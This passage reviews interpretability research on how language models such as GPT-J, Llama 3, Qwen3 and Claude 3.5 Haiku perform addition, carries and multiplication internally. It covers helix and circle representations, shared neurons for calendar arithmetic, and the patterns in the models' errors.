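A Fourier transform can find a strong pattern with period 10 in vectors that don't reveal a number's last digit. The same team, joined by Mikhail Belkin, showed this in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, from the number vectors of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to simple counts of how often each number appears in text. Counts have such peaks if, for example, people write round numbers more often than others, but it is hard to tell from a count whether the number ends in 3 or 7.

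Fu and colleagues then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and probed them for remainders, scoring the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect accuracy). For last digits, a transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. In their explanation, a peak shows only that the *average* vectors for different last digits differ. The individual vectors may vary so much around those averages that the groups overlap.

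The usable information came from the contexts in which numbers appear. When Fu and colleagues moved numbers from one text to another, the transformer's probe score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced each number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. Neither change affected the peaks. During training on ordinary text, the peaks and the probe scores grew steadily, without the late jump that occurs in grokking.

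Probes for the remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance accuracy in these networks, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 that respond to multiples of numbers such as 13. The two results are compatible, because Fu and colleagues probed the vectors that enter the network, and later layers may compute remainders that the probes didn't find in those vectors. Probes can't show whether the model uses a remainder when it adds, so that question again requires interventions.

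### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) carried out such interventions on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction or introduction before each sum. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers had clear periodic patterns, and one direction also increased steadily with the number's size. A circle combined with a steady rise forms a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the vector for a number $a$ as

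$$h_a \approx C \cdot \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The list in brackets has nine entries, one for size and two for each circle, and the matrix $C$ turns them into a vector of the model's full length, which is 4,096 in GPT-J. They chose 2, 5 and 10 because of peaks in the data. They chose 100 partly for the same reason and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

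With nine entries to adjust, a formula may fit well without describing anything the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested it by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector of the first number with the helix's version of a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the real vector, the circles without the size term, a polynomial, and a version built from nine *principal components*, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, for addition and five other tasks:

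| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Is $a$ odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

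For addition, the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect, compared with 73% for the principal components. This comparison is the most convincing part of the test because principal components preserve as much of the variation between the vectors as any nine directions can, so the helix must do better because it preserves more of what GPT-J uses to add. In further checks that support this, a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and removing the helix from the vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

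The principal components did better on three of the other tasks. Solving $x-a=0$ only requires repeating $a$, yet the helix had just 68% of the real vector's effect. The vector for a number must therefore contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

A tidy helix may also do little to improve a model's performance. Models can represent the number of characters in a line of text as a helix too, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested whether that helix helps a model decide where to break the line. Patching a cleaner helix from a specially trained copy into the original model reduced its line-breaking error only from 13.5 to 12.9.

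### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the next steps in GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn these helices into a helix for $a+b$. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 read this new helix and raise the logits of matching answers, with help from a few late attention heads.

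Patching supports each step to a different degree. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of them carried the helices of $a$ and $b$, five wrote the helix of $a+b$ into the scores, and four did some of both. At some layers, a helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last position's vector better than 27 principal components. The model could solve 80% of the sums with about 1% of its neurons active and the rest held at their averages. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They varied mainly with $a$ and $b$ in earlier layers, and mainly with $a+b$ from layer 19 onwards.

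Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the trigonometric identities to make the helix for the sum, but they did not isolate that calculation. Other methods would give the same result. Suppose a neuron, like the lookup features in Haiku, detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and writes the position of 5 on the period-10 circle. If other neurons do the same for every other pair of digits, the model gets the correct circle for the sum without adding any angles. The patching shows that GPT-J uses a helix for $a+b$, but not that it computes that helix by the Clock method.

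The evidence is weaker for Llama. Its vectors for single numbers fitted the helix well, but a helix for the sum had less effect at the last position than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified methods, perhaps because each of its MLP neurons multiplies two readings of its input. The two accounts may partly describe different models, since the clearest evidence for the helix of the sum comes from GPT-J and the clearest evidence for heuristic neurons comes from Llama.

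The heuristic and circle descriptions overlap, however. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues disabled in Llama-3.1-8B form separate groups for different periods, and the model uses the same circles for months, weekdays and hours. A neuron that responds to even sums can be described as a remainder heuristic or as part of the period-2 circle. This overlap does not settle whether many such neurons together amount to an algorithm.

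### 36+59 on four circles

For 36+59, the circles give these positions:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 1 (180°) | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 1 (72°) | 4 (288°) | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 6 (216°) | 9 (324°) | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 36 (129.6°) | 59 (212.4°) | 342° | 95 |

The first three circles show that the sum is odd, is divisible by 5 and ends in 5, though the last fact implies the other two. Sums of two numbers up to 99 range from 0 to 198, so twenty candidates remain, from 5 to 195, with every tens digit still possible. The period-100 circle reduces the candidates to 95 and 195, and the size term rules out 195. No step carries a one, because each circle drops full turns.

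If a model scores candidates as the Clock method does and gives each circle equal weight, the result is:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The closest competing answers, apart from 195, are those off by 10. GPT-J's real scores are more complicated, but its mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Zhou and colleagues had also found that most wrong answers from several other models, including GPT-4, were off by a multiple of 10.

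Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's answers that are 10 too low to the last stage, where the model turns the helix into scores for possible answers. Those scores usually repeat every 10 numbers and tend to favour smaller answers, which would explain why more of its mistakes are too low than too high. Missed carries could also produce answers that are 10 too low, but these errors should then be most common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference between those sums and others.

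### Why several noisy circles are better than one line

A model could in principle represent numbers as positions on a line and add the positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well this would work by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors. The line explained 99.7% of the variation they measured ($R^2 = 0.997$). But adding positions on the line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums under 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right. On a line that covers a hundred numbers, neighbours are so close together that a small error changes the answer.

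Representing a number on two circles allows ten times as much error in the angles as using one. On the period-100 circle, neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart, so telling 95 from 94 and 96 on that circle alone requires an angle accurate to within 1.8°. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the last digit is still correct with an error of up to 18°. Once the last digit is known, the rough size only has to be off by less than 5, which again allows an error of up to 18° on the period-100 circle. People get the same benefit from decimal digits, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out when they compare digits with a slide rule.

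The circles with periods 2 and 5 make neighbouring answers easier to tell apart, even though they add no new information, since the last digit determines both remainders. On the period-10 circle alone, 95 leads 96 by only 0.19. The period-5 circle adds 0.69 and the period-2 circle adds 2, for a total lead of 2.88. If the errors on different circles are largely independent, one bad reading is unlikely to change the last digit. The extra circles don't help against 85 or 105, which match 95 on all three short periods. This may be why models with such circles tend to miss by 10, while the model that Zhou and colleagues trained without them tended to miss by one.

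### Carries that vary continuously

These results all concern numbers that fit into one token. Qwen3 reads and writes digits one at a time, so for each digit it has to compute whether to add a carry from the columns it has not yet written. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers, and examined its last layer as it wrote the fifth digit of the answer.

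The vectors formed ten groups, one for each digit the model was about to write. Within each group they separated again by whether the incoming carry was 0, 1 or 2. Probes identified this carry with 96.8% accuracy and the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6%. The position of a vector between groups also varied smoothly with a quantity that Wen and colleagues call the *carry potential*:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \ldots$$

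Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the correct carry. For the tens digit of 36+59, $\Phi$ is 15/10, or 1.5, so the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds. If so, it should make most mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and very few when it is close to a half. Errors of one digit followed this pattern. The best fit had a typical random error of 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in error rates. With random error of that size, a model would wrongly carry about a third of the time when $\Phi$ is 0.98 but almost never when it is 0.5. This kind of carry is closer to Haiku's estimate of size than to the 1 that people write above a column.

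The interventions are less conclusive than the pattern of errors. Wen and colleagues pushed vectors from the group for 4 towards the group for 5, and the model's answer changed from 4 to 5. Vectors close to the boundary needed a smaller push. But the model's output digit is nearly determined by the last layer, so moving a vector there towards the group for 5 would probably produce a 5 however the model had calculated the carry.

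In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column's sum and the carry potential, and corrected the model's digit when the three did not agree. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. A similar procedure reached 96.0% when they supplied the true carry instead of a probe's estimate, which suggests that most of the remaining mistakes came from the carry. The improvement shows that the vectors still contained useful information when Qwen3 made a mistake, but the model may not combine a column sum and a carry in this way, since the probes and an added rule did the arithmetic here. They acknowledge that they have not traced the components that do the calculation.

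## Moving the machinery between tasks and wordings

Memorizing "6+8=14" as a string of symbols wouldn't help a model answer "What month is six months after August?", because that question contains neither an 8 nor a plus sign. The model would have to memorize the answer, February, separately. If the parts of the network that add 6 and 8 also help to produce "February", they can't simply store answers to particular strings.

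Shared parts don't rule out every kind of lookup. A model could turn August into 8 and then look up the sum of 6 and 8 in one table that many tasks use. So it also matters whether a shared part responds to one pair of numbers or to many sums with something in common. Any two tasks with numerical answers may also share the parts that write out the number, even if the model computes the answers in different ways. Questions about months avoid this problem because their answers aren't numbers.

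### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, getting 14, and then converting 14 to February. Earlier studies had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model could have started at August and moved halfway round, using the method that small networks learned for modular addition.

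They asked about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock. When the question moved forward by at most one full cycle, the model got 82% of months, 92% of weekdays and 97% of hours right. Its mistakes suggest ordinary addition rather than movement around a circle, where going from December to January should be no harder than any other step. With the months numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December, the model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, as in three months after June. It was right 68% of the time for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for sums from 25 to 36.

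To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues looked for small sets of directions in the vector at the last position that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If they copy only those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should become December, two months after October. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the starting point or the offset this way worked in 93 to 99% of tests on the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after the block, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. The same block stood out for ordinary addition, but they could separate its two operands in only 62 to 64% of tests.

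The model doesn't seem to use the 12-month circle in this step. Probes found it at the position of the month's name but couldn't reliably find it at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to emerge.

The most direct evidence comes from moving activity between tasks. Feucht and colleagues ran "6+8=" and copied the activity along the directions that carry the sum into questions about months. This should make the model answer February, the 14th month counting from January, regardless of the question. At layer 18, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. For weekdays and hours, the expected answer appeared at least 40% of the time.

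They also copied activity the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, which should then give 14. This test can distinguish a sum from a month because questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September. After the copying, one led to 9 and the other to 21, so the model has a number at this point and not yet a month.

When the model answered a months question wrongly, the correct sum still appeared in 63% of these interventions. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model reached 30 but failed to convert it to June. Many of its mistakes therefore occur in the conversion, which Feucht and colleagues did not trace.

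Across all months questions, the copying gave the expected sum over 60% of the time, but that figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high. Copying the activity for 14 also made 114 more likely, and sometimes made it the most likely answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it works with months because it never needs them. This would fit the circles they found, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so numbers that are 100 apart, such as 14 and 114, have the same position on every circle.

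### The same neurons for months and sums

The 28 neurons in layer 18 that matter for ordinary addition also matter for the other tasks. Feucht and colleagues made a separate list for each task of the neurons that write mainly to the directions carrying its answer. There were 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of the neurons on the shorter lists were also on the list for addition. These are the percentages of correct answers, with offsets of up to one cycle:

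| | Normal | 28 neurons disabled | All other MLP neurons in layer 18 disabled | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |

Accuracy without the 28 neurons was still well above chance, so other parts of the network must contribute. Disabling the neurons also lowered accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions, but the model was much worse at some wordings even with the neurons intact. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, it was right 19% of the time with the neurons and 13% without them.

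These neurons' responses are evidence against a shared table of sums. One neuron with a period of 10 responds to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. The sums are 13, 13 and 33, so the neuron tracks the last digit. We would not expect a table entry for 6+7 to respond to 16+17. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues disabled just those two, some of the probability moved from the correct month to the months on either side.

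Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where several of the researchers work, works out 6+8 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The results fit 14, but they also fit 4, 24 and 34, which as months would be April, December and October, so longer periods or some other information about size must identify the right answer. Goodfire suggests that models reuse this machinery for related tasks because they have a limited number of parameters.

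### Setting the sum by hand

If the circles determine the month, changing them should change the answer. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles using only ordinary sums, then used those probes to change the sum the circles encode in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers followed the chosen sum.

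But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which may have overwhelmed other signals that normally help to decide the answer. The experiment shows that later layers can read a sum from the circles, but it is weaker evidence that they normally rely on the circles alone. Results also varied by question. The model's answers to "seven months after January" matched most of the chosen sums, but its answers to "three months after January" mostly did not. Goodfire acknowledges that its account is incomplete for this reason.

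The later study *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tried to improve the circles instead of overriding them. Llama-3.1-8B initially got 36.3% of the months questions right, on a set with sums of up to 96. The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights to bring the circles for the starting month and the offset closer to an ideal shape. This training used only sums up to 24 and never scored the model's answers. Accuracy on the full set rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the correct months.

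Untidy circles don't fully explain the mistakes. When the researchers copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%, whereas copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activity differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training the circles must therefore have changed something else that affects accuracy, but the researchers didn't identify it.

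When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from weekday questions into addition prompts, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. When they set the sum by hand, counting Saturday as day 0 worked best. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They are more confident that it uses the addition neurons for weekdays, since disabling those neurons more than halves its accuracy.

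### Addition in citations and astronomical tables

Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses parts of its addition machinery in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" while studying 36+59, and they looked for ordinary text that activates it. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which Haiku predicts the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959+36, or 1995.

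The attribution graph for this prediction contained five features that also appear in plain sums. They worked together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. To test this in Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the last digit comes from 9+9=18. Scientific papers cite the same volumes again and again, so a model could have memorized the year, but a year stored as a single fact would be unlikely to change in this way. Although the swap is a single example, it is more informative than the feature's activity alone, which might have had no effect on the answer.

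The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so Haiku predicted it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs, where the entry after $26,880 should be about $9,000 higher and so start with 35. In each case, Haiku has to determine that it should add, and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how it does this across such different texts.

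Haiku can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. In a line of code that begins "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4+5 support the answer 9, but they also feed later features that use the 9 to reach 27. Other features respond to the type of expression and help determine which effect prevails. A memorized continuation of "4+5=" would be little use here, because the multiplication requires the value 9 as an input.

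### The same problem as symbols, a story and code

The wording of a problem can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as bare expressions, word problems and Python code. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, got 21.0% of multiplications right as bare expressions, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code. The model might use different neurons for each format, or the same neurons might work better in some formats.

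Naganna and colleagues ranked the most influential neurons separately for each format and kept those on all three lists. The lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Disabling the shared neurons quickly reduced the score for the correct answer in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. On addition and subtraction, Llama-3-8B kept nearly all of its score when the researchers left 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer intact and set the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward to their averages.

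Since every answer was a number, some of this overlap may come from neurons that only promote the final answer. The heuristic labels give some support to this. For addition, labels for digit patterns in the sum were about equally common in all three formats (808 for symbols, 800 for code and 758 for word problems). Labels for operand size varied more, from 96 for code to 175 for word problems. Of the addition neurons, 54% had the same set of labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, the share was only 20 to 25%, still above the 1 to 2% after shuffling.

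When the model solved a problem as code but failed on the bare expression, Naganna and colleagues tried to correct the mistake by rerunning the bare expression with the shared neurons' activity from the successful run. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, activity from word problems corrected about 90%, while activity from code gave less consistent results. Using activity from random neurons corrected almost nothing.

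They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a separate one. But a transplant could succeed just by copying the answer into the failed run. Probes could read the answer in Llama-3-8B from layer 19 onward, and the transplants covered layers 16 to the end. If the donor run had already computed 95, its neurons could have raised the score of 95 directly, whatever had gone wrong in the failed run.

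A donor with different operands would help settle this. Suppose the failed problem is 36+59 and the transplanted activity comes from 21+17. If the model answers 38, the transplant has copied the donor's answer, but if it answers 95, the transplant has restored the model's ability to add the numbers in its own prompt. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched operands, but the results they discuss compare only matching donors with random neurons. That comparison can't distinguish the two explanations, because random neurons carry little information about either the answer or the method.

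The repairs show that activity from one format still works in another, so the formats share a way of representing the answer, or something close to it. They don't show that the model adds in the same way in each format. Feucht and colleagues' swaps inside layer 18, just before its MLP block, are better evidence of a shared way of adding, because they moved only a starting month or an offset, and the receiving run still had to do the addition.

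### Where the sharing stops

Before a model can add two numbers at the last position, it has to move them there, and this step seems to depend more on the wording. *All for One* tested how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs to add three numbers, as in 3+4+5. For the first 15 layers, the researchers kept each token from receiving information about the others by replacing its vector with an average over prompts that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. For the next two layers, the last position could read from the earlier ones. After that, it had to produce the answer without reading from them again.

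This stripped-down network still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right, so the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass on the subtotal. The same layout kept fewer correct answers for other bare expressions, with 85% for sums of two numbers and 71% for products. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had AI agents re-examine the components of the circuit for three numbers. Agents based on two different models both recovered its main structure for moving the operands. This is modest support because the agents may have remembered the published result. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for circuits in naturally trained models.

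The stripped-down network can handle simple phrases such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but Naganna and colleagues report that it fails on word problems and code, which they think need extra components to interpret the text. A word problem may mention several quantities before making clear what to do with them, and working that out probably requires the model to move information between earlier tokens. A model could therefore use the same neurons to add in every format but different routes to get the numbers to them.

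Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared such routes across ten tasks in five models. For each task, they found the 2.5% of connections between components that mattered most. They then tested each circuit on the other tasks by replacing the activity on all remaining connections with activity from a prompt that had a different answer. The scores measure faithfulness: 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than the other prompt. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

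| Circuit found for | Calculating with digits | Calculating with number words | Spelling out an expression | Finding the first operation | Finding the head word of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Calculating with number words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Finding the first operation | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
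| Finding the head word of a phrase | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" are nearly interchangeable, even though the prompts contain different tokens. The calculation circuits preserve less than half of the ability to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, which involves the same expression but no calculation. The separation is weaker in the other direction. The spelling circuit scores 0.41 on calculation, compared with only 0.58 for the calculation circuit itself. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuit transfers this well because its fixed size gives it more connections than spelling needs. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits did transfer less well when the researchers used the smallest circuit that was good enough for its own task.

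Kisako and colleagues also tested an old idea from linguistics, that sentences and arithmetic expressions are nested in similar ways. In 6 + 2 * 5, the 2 and the 5 belong together, much as "many" and "students" do in "many students study". If models used the same machinery for both, a circuit that finds the first operation in an expression should help to find the head word of a phrase. That circuit scored only 0.26 on phrases, and the phrase circuit scored 0.12 on expressions. High scores by other language circuits at finding the first operation are weak evidence of shared machinery, since even a circuit for subject-verb agreement reached 0.40. These scores covered only the first token of each answer. When the researchers scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, most of the language circuits did worse at finding the first operation.

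The circuit for finding the first operation was also poor at calculation, with a score of 0.29. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may combine several terms at once, perhaps with heuristics, instead of working through an expression in the order taught at school. The experiments in *All for One* show that the last position can add three numbers without receiving a subtotal from an earlier token. This is consistent with the suggestion, but the last position might still compute a subtotal itself in the later layers.

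## Long numbers and multiplication: evidence from errors and from training

Most of the arithmetic that researchers have traced inside language models involves short numbers. Llama 3 writes the answer to 226−68 as one token, and a few rules about size and digits are enough to identify it. Longer numbers take several tokens, and the digits of a product depend on each other in more complicated ways than those of a sum. Models make many more mistakes on these problems, and the pattern of those mistakes gives further evidence of how they calculate.

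### Carries and the order of writing

Column addition starts on the right, but a language model normally writes its answer from the left. Before it writes the first digit, it has to work out whether a carry will reach that column, and the carry may start at the other end of the number. For example, 147+252 is 399, with no carries, but 147+253 is 400. In the second sum, the units make 10 and pass 1 to the tens, which also make 10 and pass 1 to the hundreds, so the first digit is 4 instead of 3.

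When two numbers are added, a carry into a column affects the carry out of it only if the column's own digits add up to 9. Two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, so a model that uses only the next column to the right can usually predict whether to add a carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models use only that column, adding no carry if its digits sum to less than 9, adding one if they sum to more than 9, and guessing if they sum to exactly 9.

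They tested the idea on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, and on Llama-3-8B. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the hundreds digit, probes could read some information about the tens digit but identified the units digit less than 24% of the time at every layer. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right, in percent:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
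|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252+163 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens make 9, carry from the units | 246+155 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
| Tens make 9, no carry | 256+142 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their mistakes on sums where the rule doesn't determine the answer, but they got more of these sums right than the rule predicts. The tens digits add up to 9 in both 246+155 and 256+142, so a model that used only those digits could not tell that the first sum carries into the hundreds and the second doesn't. However it guesses, its accuracies on these two types of sum should add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so the units digits must have some influence.

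Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of hundreds digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. Because 9 is the most common total, the rule should reach only about 95% with random digits.

The carry potential that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B may fit these results better. For the hundreds digit of 246+155 it is 0.9+0.11=1.01, and for 256+142 it is 0.9+0.08=0.98. Both are so close to 1 that a small error changes the carry. If the units digits are random and a model has the random error they fitted to Qwen3, it would be right about 69% of the time when a carry arrives and 76% when none does. This is a rough comparison between different models, but the carry potential predicts better-than-chance accuracy, which a strict one-digit lookahead does not.

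Llama-3-8B was accurate on these sums because it writes all three digits as one token. It writes a six-digit answer as two tokens, and the first depends on whether the second produces a carry. It was still accurate on sums such as 111,721+111,435, where the hundreds digits produce the carry themselves. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply on sums such as 111,382+111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and a carry from the tens has to pass through them into the first token. The carry potential may again explain this, since 382+634 is 1,016, only just enough to carry.

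Adding more numbers at once makes carries harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column totals leave the carry uncertain. Llama-3-8B, given no worked examples, got 99% of sums of two three-digit numbers right, 60% of sums of four and 11% of sums of six. The lookahead rule predicts that the leading digit will be less accurate when there are more numbers to add, and the results for Mistral and Gemma roughly matched this prediction when the prompt included one worked example. Estimating the sum with a fixed amount of random error would not produce this decline. The error would have to grow as the model combines more digits, which seems plausible.

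Qwen3 seems to be better at adding up a column than at working out its carry. When Wen and colleagues corrected its digits using the true column total, accuracy reached 90.5%, compared with 96.0% using the true carry. This fits the evidence in *Modular Arithmetic* that carries in Llama 3 8B come from outside the neurons for each digit.

### Why the middle of a product is hardest

Multiplication needs carries too, but each column first has to combine several products of digits. For 36×59:

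| Column | Products of digits | Total with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6×9 = 54 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 6×5 + 3×9 = 57 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 = 15 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The answer is 2,124. In general, if $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the running total for column $k$ is

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \lfloor t_{k-1}/10 \rfloor$$

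and the digit in that column is the remainder of $t_k$ when divided by 10. (For the units column, there is no carry to add.)

Two four-digit numbers have 16 such products. The last digit of the answer depends on only one of them, and the first digit depends mostly on the numbers' rough size. But the fourth digit from the right depends on 10 products, four directly and six through carries, and the fifth depends on 13. Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit works for 36+59 but is little use here, because the estimate would have to be within 5 of the true eight-digit product.

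Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an early explanation of such failures in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, though that figure is now only of historical interest. They also trained GPT-3 further on multiplication, and it did very well on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. They then broke each problem into a graph of small steps and checked which parts of the graph had appeared in the training examples. Parts of the graphs for problems the model got right had appeared more often than parts of the graphs for problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model matched pieces of a calculation to pieces it had seen, without learning a general procedure. Matching pieces is different from looking up whole answers, and the features for pairs of last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be examples of such pieces.

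Pretrained models and models trained specially to multiply provide different kinds of evidence. Researchers have found heuristic neurons for multiplication in Llama 3, a pretrained model, but only for short products. For longer products, the evidence from pretrained models comes mostly from their errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five small open models for 16,991 products, from one digit times one digit to three digits times four, with no written steps. The models got between 25% and 61% right.

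Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. The model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, but in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even. Chance would give about 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits match. Whether a tens digit is odd or even is easier to work out than the digit itself. For 36×59, 6×5 is even, 3×9 is odd and the carry of 5 is odd, so the digit must be even. The model could have such a rule and still be unable to choose between 2, 4 and 8.

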